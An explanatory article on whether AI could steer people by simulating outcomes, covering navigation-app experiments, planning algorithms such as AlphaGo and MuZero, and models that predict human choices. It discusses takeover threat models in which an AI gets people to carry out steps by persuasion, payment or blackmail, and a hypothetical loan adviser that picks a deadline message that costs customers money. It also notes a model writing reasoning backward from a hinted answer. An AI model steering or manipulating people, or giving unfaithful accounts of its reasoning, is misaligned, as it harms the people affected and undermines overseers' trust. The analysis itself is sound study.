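# Can AI steer human decisions by simulating outcomes, and would that make people its tools?

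## What does it mean to say that AI could steer events and use people as tools?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines that do work which otherwise takes human thought and to the effort to build them. Many of these machines produce something that people act on, such as a route, a diagnosis, a list of videos or a reply in a conversation. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that wording element by element.

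A system steers when it selects an output because of the effect it predicts that output will have on events or people, or when training has shaped it so that its outputs have such an effect. Steering is narrower than influence, which can be a side effect. The worry is that a sufficiently capable system could simulate many courses of events, some of them containing models of people, and find the one that scores best. It could then say or do whatever leads people to follow that course, so that they carry out a plan they had no part in making.

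### Five claims

That worry bundles together five claims:

1. The system has a world model, meaning a part that predicts what follows from a given situation and action, and this model covers people as well as things.
2. The system generates and compares many simulated runs, each an imagined course of events that starts from a candidate action.
3. It picks its output by the predicted result.
4. That output changes what people do.
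5. By acting as they do, people serve ends that they did not set.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be false while the others are true. A system can plan in great detail using a model of roads or prices that doesn't predict any person's choices. It can choose the first output whose predicted result is good enough, without comparing many. It can run thousands of simulations and give them all to a human analyst, so that its output doesn't depend on which simulation had the best result. People may ignore the output, or may have been about to do the same thing anyway. They may also follow it to pursue a goal that is entirely their own.

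Refuting any one of the first three claims is enough to reject the conclusion that machines make plans that use people. The weaker conclusion, that people end up serving goals they did not set, could still be true because it doesn't require any planning.

### The case of a navigation app

A navigation app can inform, predict or steer. It informs when it colours a road red to show slow traffic. It predicts when it estimates how long a trip starting at half past eight will take. Either can change traffic, since drivers act on what they read. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that alter what they predict, gives the example of a service that forecasts light traffic on a road. Drivers switch to that road and it fills up, so the forecast turns out wrong, though nobody meant it to affect traffic.

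In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) used simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, built from GPS records and road maps, to estimate how large such unplanned effects could get. They gave a growing share of the simulated drivers the routes that services such as Google Maps and TomTom recommend, and let the rest find their own way with small errors. In heavy traffic, with every driver following the app, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome, depending on the service. Each driver got a route meant to suit that driver, but together they crowded onto the main roads. In Rome, wide use of some services raised average emissions above the level with no app, by 9% in the worst case. However, the researchers had requested routes for future dates, so the services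 based them on typical traffic and could not react to jams in the simulation. Live services can react to jams, and may spread drivers out better.

Several French towns have had the opposite problem. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*, navigation apps there moved cars off the main roads and onto secondary roads too light for the traffic.

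None of this amounts to steering the traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that the services' secret algorithms choose each route for one driver's trip, with the state of the city's roads as a by-product. Google has since tried to steer traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. Google's researchers selected roughly 100 congested road segments in each city and, on some days but not others, altered the Google Maps algorithm to penalise routes that used them. The app then sent drivers around those segments where another route took about as long. Under 2% of the observed trips got a different recommendation. Speeds rose by about 2% at the median on the targeted segments, and by around 0.35% over all the roads that gained or lost traffic. These effects are small, and Google is reporting on its own product. The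 paper adds that no leading navigation service yet optimises routes across the whole system as standard. But Google did change its recommendations in order to change the traffic, and traffic speeds rose slightly as a result.

Even so, the experiment only partly satisfies the five claims. The app compared routes, and some drivers went another way. But it was the engineers who expected congestion to ease, and they chose the segments from past traffic. Arora and Kreidieh do not describe any model of drivers' choices inside the app. The rerouted drivers did serve a goal they had not set, faster traffic across the city, and lost little time themselves.

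Ordinary routing requires less of them than that. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues at Google, 2021) used a simulation of Salt Lake City to estimate that the app's users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, and that those it sent a different way saved 12.5%. A driver who gets to her own destination sooner has taken advice, and nobody has used her as a tool.

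### Tools, agents and objectives

Roughly, a tool serves a purpose that its user sets and takes no action of its own towards an end, while an agent acts towards an end over several steps and adjusts its actions to what happens. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on how to define an agent. It adopts a demanding definition by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, on which an agent performs increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions in several domains with limited external control. Castelfranchi's 1995 definition, collected in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), requires only behaviour oriented towards a certain state of the world. A lot of ordinary machinery would meet that definition.

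Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. An experimenter can check whether a system meets this definition. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times in ten and in the left-hand square otherwise. A mouse that heads right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will head left. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't meet the definition, because it would stay as it was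 if the pipe were widened.

The same test separates steering from mere influence. Suppose a navigation app's recommendations began to affect the city's traffic in some new way. An app that considers only the individual trip and assumes typical traffic would keep recommending the same routes. In Google's experiment the recommendations would change, but only because the engineers would pick other segments. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat in the same position. If the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error. Once training ends and the learned behaviour is frozen, the system will generally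 fail the test, while the training process passes it. The definition of steering therefore has to include training, because a system that does no planning when someone uses it may still push people in a consistent direction if its training rewarded outputs that did so.

A system's objective is the quantity used to score its outcomes. Training rewards it, or a planner (a system that compares the predicted outcomes of several candidate outputs) tries to maximize it. The European Commission distinguishes explicit objectives, which a developer writes into the system, from implicit ones, which an observer can only infer from its behaviour or underlying assumptions. It also separates both from the provider's intended purpose. An office assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to help a department get through its work. So an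 "end that people did not set" might be the machine's objective or the provider's purpose, and the two can differ. Whether present systems are agents at all, or only elaborate tools, is a separate dispute.

Lastly, a model of a person is a world model, or part of one, that predicts what a person or group will choose. It need not resemble a mind. Even a table of how many drivers accept a two-minute detour is a crude model of a person.

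### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Steering is central to how Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define intelligence. Their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Reason's sceptical review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes their definition of intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world".

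*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, defends the definition. It argues that intelligence is like an engine, which people recognise by the work it does rather than by its internal parts. The stock market does the work of predicting share prices, and Stockfish, a chess program, does the work of steering the board towards positions in which it has won, though the two have almost nothing in common internally.

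Prediction has an objective measure, which the supplement explains by starting with a scoring rule that fails. Suppose a system gives an event an 80% chance, and its score is the probability it announced for whatever then happens. If it announces 80%, its average score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement has 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If it announces 100%, its average score is 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Using the logarithm of the announced probability fixes this, because the average score, 0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log (1 − *q*), is highest when the announced probability *q* is 0.8. The logarithmic score also gives the same total whether the system predicts the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other. Since all predictions are checked against the same world and there is one good way to score them, strong predictors with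 the same information tend to agree.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to show that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, a scale of how much it favours each outcome. Reality can correct the beliefs but not the utility function, just as two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. If this is right, a system that gets better at predicting people does not acquire better aims towards them as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares do not suppose that real machines keep prediction and steering separate, since good prediction often takes experiments, and experiments take planning.

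The supplement names the scoring rule and the theorem behind the definition, so the complaint that the definition rests on unstated formal results is unfair. However, the theorem proves less than the passage needs. In its original form, it takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utility function. Leonard Savage later derived both from a chooser's preferences. Neither result shows that any particular machine is an efficient chooser or will become one.

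The objection that the definition is vague is stronger. Steering in general has no unit of measurement, as prediction does. The chess engine Stockfish plays under fixed rules with an agreed way to win, and we can't tell from the definition how far that kind of skill carries over to a town council or a marriage.

The definition also does not establish the last two of the five claims. It describes a system that models the world and selects outputs by their results, but this does not show that people will go along. Kraus (2025) makes this point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. He accepts talk of what a machine "wants" in the mundane sense that a chess engine behaves as if it wants to win, but he denies that intelligence is the same as power. Cheap AI monitors could watch a system for signs of malice, laboratories could tighten their security,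 and other people and machines could resist. Unlike a chess opponent, who has to answer every move, a person using an AI system can close the app.

### Three meanings of "tool of AI"

"Men have become the tools of their tools," Henry David Thoreau wrote in his journal on 14 July 1845, according to *Henry David Thoreau Quotations*. He repeated the line in the opening chapter of *Walden*, where the tools are farms and houses, and men who once picked fruit when they were hungry and sheltered under trees have become farmers and housekeepers. A farm has no model of the farmer and selects nothing, but its upkeep determines how he spends his day. This older worry doesn't depend on machines being able to plan. With AI, the phrase can mean three different things.

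A person may carry out a step that a machine has chosen. Software cannot sign for a parcel or take a flask across a laboratory, but it might find someone who will. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) suggests persuasion, payment and blackmail as means, and cites donations to a language model's account on X as an early sign. To be a tool in this sense, a person must be carrying out a step the machine chose, toward an end the person did not set. The person may know where the instruction came from and be glad of the money, because being a tool does not require being deceived, any more than ordinary employment does.

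An AI may also shape people's choices without their noticing and without giving an instruction they could refuse. A driver offered an alternative route of similar length cannot tell from the route that it is meant to relieve a junction across town. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how firms whose predictions influence people's behaviour strongly enough can steer whole populations towards more profitable outcomes. Where the AI's objective simply encodes what the firm that owns it wants, these people seem better described as tools of the firm than of the AI. Because people cannot see this influence on themselves, the evidence has to come from comparisons, such as Google's between days with and without the altered routing.

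The last meaning concerns people who are formally in charge but only approve, such as a loan officer who signs what the software recommends or an engineer who accepts a change to a program after a glance. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system has some independence of action if it produces a recommendation that no human controlled or exactly specified, so the software may have made the choice before the loan officer sees the form. Her approval is a real check only if she would have refused a bad recommendation, and that depends on her having the time, information and standing to do so. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans can be almost perfect agents in some settings and "manipulable like tools in others". By the test applied earlier to the mouse, an officer who would sign any recommendation is, in that role, in the same position as the rock.

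## How does a machine choose an action by simulating what would follow?

A planner generates several candidate actions and uses its world model to simulate what would follow each one from the present situation. It simulates each candidate many times, because the same action can lead to different outcomes. It then scores every simulation by its objective, averages the scores for each candidate, and outputs the candidate with the highest average.

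In symbols, suppose the planner makes *N* simulated runs that begin with action *a*, and run number *i* gets the score *R*ᵢ. The estimated value of the action is

*Q*(*a*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *R*ᵢ, with the sum running from *i* = 1 to *N*,

and the planner picks the action for which *Q*(*a*) is highest.

Everyday software may do a simple version of this. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an online essay, quotes a description of Google Maps by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. As he understood it, the app scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. He also noted that the calculation can be the same whether the software displays the best action or carries it out.

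### Three messages about a loan

Suppose a lender's automated adviser can send a customer one of three messages about a loan. One shows the full cost in a table, another warns that the offer ends on Friday, and the third quotes a satisfied borrower. The adviser runs a model of a person, trained on past customers, 1,000 times for each message. In each run, the adviser records how much better or worse off the loan leaves the simulated customer, or zero if the customer doesn't sign. The figures are invented.

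| Message | Customers who sign | Average gain to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost table | 22% | $30 |
| Deadline | 41% | −$25 |
| Testimonial | 35% | $5 |

If the objective is sign-ups, *R* is 1 for a signature and 0 otherwise, so *Q* is the share who sign, and the adviser sends the deadline. If *R* is the customer's gain in dollars, the adviser sends the cost table. Both cases use the same customer model, messages and 3,000 runs. Both messages steer the customer, but only the deadline costs the customer money on average.

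The lender could also combine the two objectives. Suppose it earns $100 per signature and adds the customer's gain, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own. The deadline then scores 41 − 25*w*, the testimonial 35 + 5*w* and the cost table 22 + 30*w*. The deadline scores highest when *w* is below 0.2, meaning the lender values a customer's dollar at less than twenty cents of its own. The testimonial scores highest between 0.2 and 0.52, and the cost table above 0.52.

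### Sampling error and model error

With 1,000 runs, the 41% has a standard error of √(0.41 × 0.59 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of a limited number of runs and the average the model would give over unlimited runs. Halving it takes four times as many runs. The deadline leads the testimonial by six points, so with 1,000 runs for each message the adviser will rarely rank the two wrongly. With only 100 runs each, the standard error on the 41% rises to 4.9 points, and the testimonial would come out ahead about one time in five.

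Picking the best of many candidates also biases the estimate upward. If the adviser tried fifty messages that would all score 35% in the long run, with 100 runs each, the best one would typically score about 46% by luck. With enough runs, this bias would become negligible too.

Running more simulations does not correct a wrong model. Suppose real customers have grown tired of deadlines and only 30% would sign after receiving one. A million runs would still give 41%, with a standard error of 0.05 points, and the adviser would keep sending the deadline even though the testimonial would bring in more signatures. Comparing more candidates can make this worse, because the search tends to find messages that the model overrates. Only a comparison with what real customers do can reveal the mistake, so experiments are needed to find out how accurate models of people are.

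### Spending runs on the promising branches

The loan adviser acts once, but in a game or a negotiation, each action brings a reply and then another choice, so the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate this number at roughly *b* to the power *d*, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a position and *d* is the length of the game. For the board game Go, *b* is about 250 and *d* about 150, so the number has about 360 digits. A planner can try only a tiny fraction of these sequences, so it has to choose which ones are most useful to simulate.

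Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations as it simulates, and returns most often to the branches that have scored well. According to Baier's *Research Summary*, the method needs only a generative model, one that can produce sample outcomes, and not explicit probabilities. A program that could imitate a customer's replies would therefore be enough, even if nobody had written down how likely each reply was.

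*Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006) borrows its rule for choosing branches from the problem of a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and those he has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the method converges on the right answer as the number of runs grows, and they bounded the sampling error for a finite number of runs. The proofs take the model as given, so they don't protect against errors in it, such as the lender's mistake about deadlines.

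AlphaGo, the Go program that Silver and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, stores three numbers for every move in its tree: the average score *Q* of the simulations that passed through it, the number of visits *N*, and a prior *P*, which is the probability a neural network assigned to the move before any search. At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, where *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*).

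Suppose one move has averaged 0.55 over 99 visits and has a prior of 0.4, while a second scored 0.50 on its only visit and has a prior of 0.2. If the constant of proportionality is 1, their bonuses are 0.004 and 0.1. Adding each bonus to the move's average gives 0.554 for the first and 0.600 for the second, so the search visits the second move next. If that move's average stays at 0.50, two more visits reduce its bonus to 0.05 and its total to 0.550, and the search returns to the first move. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

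The priors came from a network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict human experts' moves. It was right 57% of the time. Another network estimated who would win from a given position, and AlphaGo combined that estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

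AlphaGo contained a crude model of human players, a network that imitated their moves. Silver and colleagues also had a stronger network, which had improved by playing against versions of itself and beat the imitator in more than 80% of games. But the search worked better with the imitator's suggestions, which they write is presumably because humans pick a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo had no model of Fan Hui in particular. In an informal game, he answered one of its moves with a reply it had not predicted, and said afterwards that he preferred the predicted one. A Go program can tolerate such misses because an opponent who departs from the best play only makes the program's task easier.

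### Planning with a learned world model

AlphaGo could simulate Go exactly, because the rules determine what every move does to the board, but no such rules exist for how customers behave. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, showed that a planner can learn its world model from experience. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. From a hidden state and a hypothetical action, it computes the next hidden state and the immediate reward, and it repeats that step to simulate a run. It also estimates from each hidden state which action to prefer and how well things will go from there, and tree search uses those estimates.

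MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. It also beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, its search performed as well as one that used a perfect model, even with up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in those games. They did not test that explanation, but the plateau is what one would expect if model error had replaced sampling error as the main source of error.

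MuZero's hidden state is trained only to predict rewards, good actions and eventual results, so it need not resemble the screen or contain enough information to redraw it. This saves a great deal of work. But if the lender's planner were built this way and trained on sign-ups, training would not require it to represent what happens to customers after they sign, unless that helped it predict whether they would sign. Its model could therefore leave out the last column of the table.

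The 2019 version also had two limits that matter for people. Its world model was deterministic, so it predicted only one result for each action, and it did not directly address games such as poker, where players hold hidden information. Researchers have since trained world models on video, and robots have used them to choose movements by comparing predicted results. Predicting whether someone will sign for a loan is still much harder than predicting how a cup will slide across a table.

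### Look-ahead inside a trained network

MuZero played the Atari games well even with a single simulation per move, which in effect left its network to choose without comparing options. Schrittwieser and colleagues took this to suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. If so, a system may look ahead even if it has no visible planning loop.

The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which picks a move in one pass through its layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network does not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board and copied the network's internal values for a single square from the changed position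 into the original one. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually often. Replacing its values at one layer was enough, on average, to cut a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Most other squares mattered far less. A probe, a small model trained to read a network's internal values, could identify the second move's square with 92% accuracy, against 15% in a copy of the network with random settings.

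Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does this varies greatly with the position.

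Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network had the right answer partway through and then dropped it, often in favour of a quieter move. Some of the dropped answers led to immediate checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network away from its late preference for safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. So an investigator who found that a system had predicted a customer's reaction would still have to show that the prediction determined the message.

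Researchers can study whether a language model plans ahead by looking at how it writes rhymes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an experiment on the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line about a man who had to grab a carrot, the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed that representation, the new line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures a fraction of the model's computation.

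Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). By altering a model's internal values at the end of the first line, they could often change the second line's rhyme and the words leading up to it. For example, the ending of one model's line about soaring changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". They conclude that even the smallest of these models plan ahead.

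Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test. They count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead to it. They had Qwen-3 models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only because "accountant" is coming. The 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, and suppressing its internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely. In couplets, they could push the larger models towards a new rhyme, but the words the models wrote before it made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

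The two groups disagree about how far a planned rhyme shapes the rest of the line, partly because they test for it differently. The effect of model size is less disputed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that signs of a planned rhyme at the line break are stronger in larger Gemma-3 models, rising on its measure from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. That result comes from probes, and Hanna and Ameisen warn that a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. In all these rhyming experiments, the model plans a word or a sound. None of the experiments tested whether the model predicts how a reader would respond, which it would need to do to steer the reader.

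### Comparing many lines of reasoning

Developers can also put a language model inside a loop. Software runs the model on the same question many times, collects the different lines of reasoning, and returns either the most common answer or the one that a scoring model rates highest. Choosing the highest-rated answer resembles the planner's formula, but the score usually estimates whether the answer is correct, and nothing simulates a course of events. The procedure becomes planning if the candidates are actions and the text works out what would follow from each, for example how a customer would react to each of the lender's three messages. The language model then serves as the world model, and sampling it a thousand times will not remove its errors about borrowers.

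Researchers disagree about how well language models plan in writing. Maar and colleagues cite several studies, the latest from 2025, that found clear limits. They also cite the argument that a system that spends a fixed time on each word cannot be reasoning in a principled way. That argument is weaker against a model that writes out its intermediate steps, because writing more text gives it more computation.

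Written reasoning is also an unreliable record of how a system made its choice. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes started from the hinted answer and worked backwards to find steps that led to it. Similarly, if a log shows a model weighing three messages and choosing the one about the deadline, the model may have made that choice first and written the reasoning to justify it.

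### Could the simulation cover a whole society?

None of the systems described here simulates society at large. AlphaGo, MuZero and Leela play games, and a navigation app can score routes with a model of traffic. These cases can't rule out that someone has deployed a system with a much wider model, but they aren't evidence that anyone has.

The main obstacle to simulating a whole society would be building a model in which the simulated people react to the action, and to one another, much as real people would. The number of runs would be a smaller problem. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a measure passes, 1,000 independent runs give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, whether the model contains one person or a million. Each run would take more computation with a million people, but the planner wouldn't have to try every combination of what they might do.

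## How well can AI predict what people will do, and how far ahead?

AI systems predict the average behaviour of a group fairly well, one person's choices much less well, and the course of a life poorly. In each case, the score means little unless it is compared with that of a simple guess. The kind of prediction needed depends on the plan. The loan adviser in the previous section only had to know what share of customers would sign after each message, not which ones. A plan that depends on one particular clerk leaving a door unlocked needs a prediction about that clerk, and a plan that runs for years may need predictions about who will lose a job or fall ill.

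### The next choice in an experiment

Centaur is a single model designed to predict many kinds of human choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned, or further trained, Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a data set of more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. A typical entry describes two slot machines, then lists each key the participant pressed and the points it earned. The researchers trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%.

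They scored each model by the logarithmic rule from the first section, averaged over all choices and with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models psychologists had built for each task scored 0.56, and plain Llama scored 0.58. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a 64% chance, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

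Centaur also predicted people's choices better than the specialised model after some changes to the experiments. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships, and when other researchers' participants played the same game with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. With three slot machines instead of two, the scores were 0.42 and 0.98. Logic questions modelled on a law school admission test were harder, since Binz and colleagues had kept all logical reasoning studies out of the training data. Centaur did better than Llama on them, but its score of 1.65 means it typically gave people's actual answers a probability of just 19%.

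Critics suspect that much of this accuracy comes from patterns in the key presses, such as a habit of pressing the same key again. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks where Centaur best fits people's behaviour, or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It beat them on two when given only the sequence of key presses.

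However, Centaur did better still with the full text, and a broader test suggests that models do use the details of the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and blanked out different parts of the text in 27 experiments. Hiding what participants saw and what feedback they got removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and left them predicting worse than chance. A model can evidently predict a lot from habit on some tasks, but habit can't explain the results as a whole.

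Oh and Gobet also found that a model's size hardly matters for predicting new participants in experiments it was trained on. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion, and eight models of different sizes scored within 0.028 of one another. They suggest that these scores are close to a noise ceiling, the limit set by randomness in human choices, though they say the training method may be the limit instead. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, the same eight models' scores spanned 0.244, and the largest model in each family did best. So a bigger model may be little better at predicting a choice that researchers have already studied thousands of times, but much better at predicting a new one, such as how people will respond to a planner's new message.

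### Running the model forward

All these scores measure how well a model predicts one step ahead. Before each prediction, the model receives everything the real participant has done so far. A planner simulating a conversation that hasn't happened yet has no such record, so it must feed each predicted choice back into the model to predict the next one.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* how a model can pass the easier test and fail this one. Someone might play the left-hand slot machine for 55 rounds, realise that it has stopped paying, and play the right-hand one for the next 45. A rule that predicts each choice will match the person's last one is wrong only once in 99 predictions. When the same rule runs by itself, it never changes machines, so it misses the one change in the person's behaviour.

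Centaur showed a milder form of this problem. In a game where the better slot machine became the worse one after 50 rounds, Centaur switched only weakly to the other machine when it worked from its own earlier choices, and in some runs it never adapted. Plain Llama was worse at predicting the next choice but switched more convincingly. The comparison data for this game came from a standard learning model, not people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people do on this test, which is not part of Psych-101.

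The two groups disagree about the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's simulated players earned about as much as people, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices did not change with the number of rounds left the way people's do. Matching people's average reward is easier than matching how they respond to the number of rounds left. Simulated participants can still be useful in research. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed on Centaur's choices can carry over to people, based on tests against ten held-back human experiments. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by economists and others, treats simulation and prediction as separate uses that need separate validation.

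Researchers also dispute whether Centaur works anything like a mind. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one well-known learning task, without training them on it, and the models fit human choices about as well as Centaur did. They conclude that a good fit is not evidence of a human-like mechanism. Science (2025) reported that sceptics had pointed to Centaur's superhuman reaction times and its ability to recall an excessive number of digits. A planner doesn't need a human-like mechanism as long as the predictions hold. But if the simulated borrowers remember every line of a contract, the lender's planner will overrate the message that shows the full cost in a table.

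### Groups

Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) took a much simpler approach in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a profile of a few traits, each rated from 1 to 5, and had it play ten roles in classic economic games, such as splitting a sum of money with a stranger. Without a profile, the model made the same one or two choices nearly every time. The researchers then looked for the mixture of profiles whose choices came closest to those of real players, using data on 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in more than 35 countries. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to reproduce most of the spread of human choices in most of the games.

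This description is compact, but the researchers set the mixture separately for each game after seeing how people had played it, so it isn't a forecast. Also, many of the players were students in classrooms with no money at stake.

Surveys allow a stricter test, because researchers can hold back questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the prediction right. On held-back questions, the paper's specialised model had an error of 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model using demographic data and 5.6% for assuming that every group answers as the whole country does. Those questions came from survey series that the specialised model had trained on. On new questions, its error was 4.7%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, had an error of 3.3%.

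Errors of this size are acceptable for a pollster but may be too large for the loan adviser, whose best message led the next by six percentage points. If the model were off by 4.5 points on each message, in opposite directions, it could rank them wrongly. As the previous section explained, more runs would not fix this.

### Individuals

Jackson and colleagues also tried to fit individual players. For 448 of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, about a quarter, they could find no profile that came within 10% of the person's choices on average. They then left out one game, chose each player's profile from the other games, and used it to predict the missing one. The error was 1.11 times that of a statistical model trained on how other people had played the missing game. Guessing the choice of a randomly drawn person gave 1.43 times that error. The 1.11 figure is slightly optimistic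 because it uses whichever number of traits worked best in each game, which was known only after the predictions were tested.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected far more about each person. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in questionnaires and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 tries to predict each participant's answers from the interview and from survey answers that don't reveal the one being predicted.

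| What the model predicted | From demographic facts only | From interview and survey | Participant's own answers two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the General Social Survey (accuracy) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality scores (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Choices in economic games (average error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Choosing the most common answer to every survey question would have been right 59.3% of the time, and using a list of demographic facts barely improved on that. The interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between that accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers. This is a strong result for opinions, but it did not extend to the games, which are more relevant to steering people because participants had to decide what to do with money. Two hours of conversation did not improve predictions of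 those decisions.

Peng, Gui and colleagues got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). A digital twin is a language model given a real person's data and asked to answer as that person. The researchers built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

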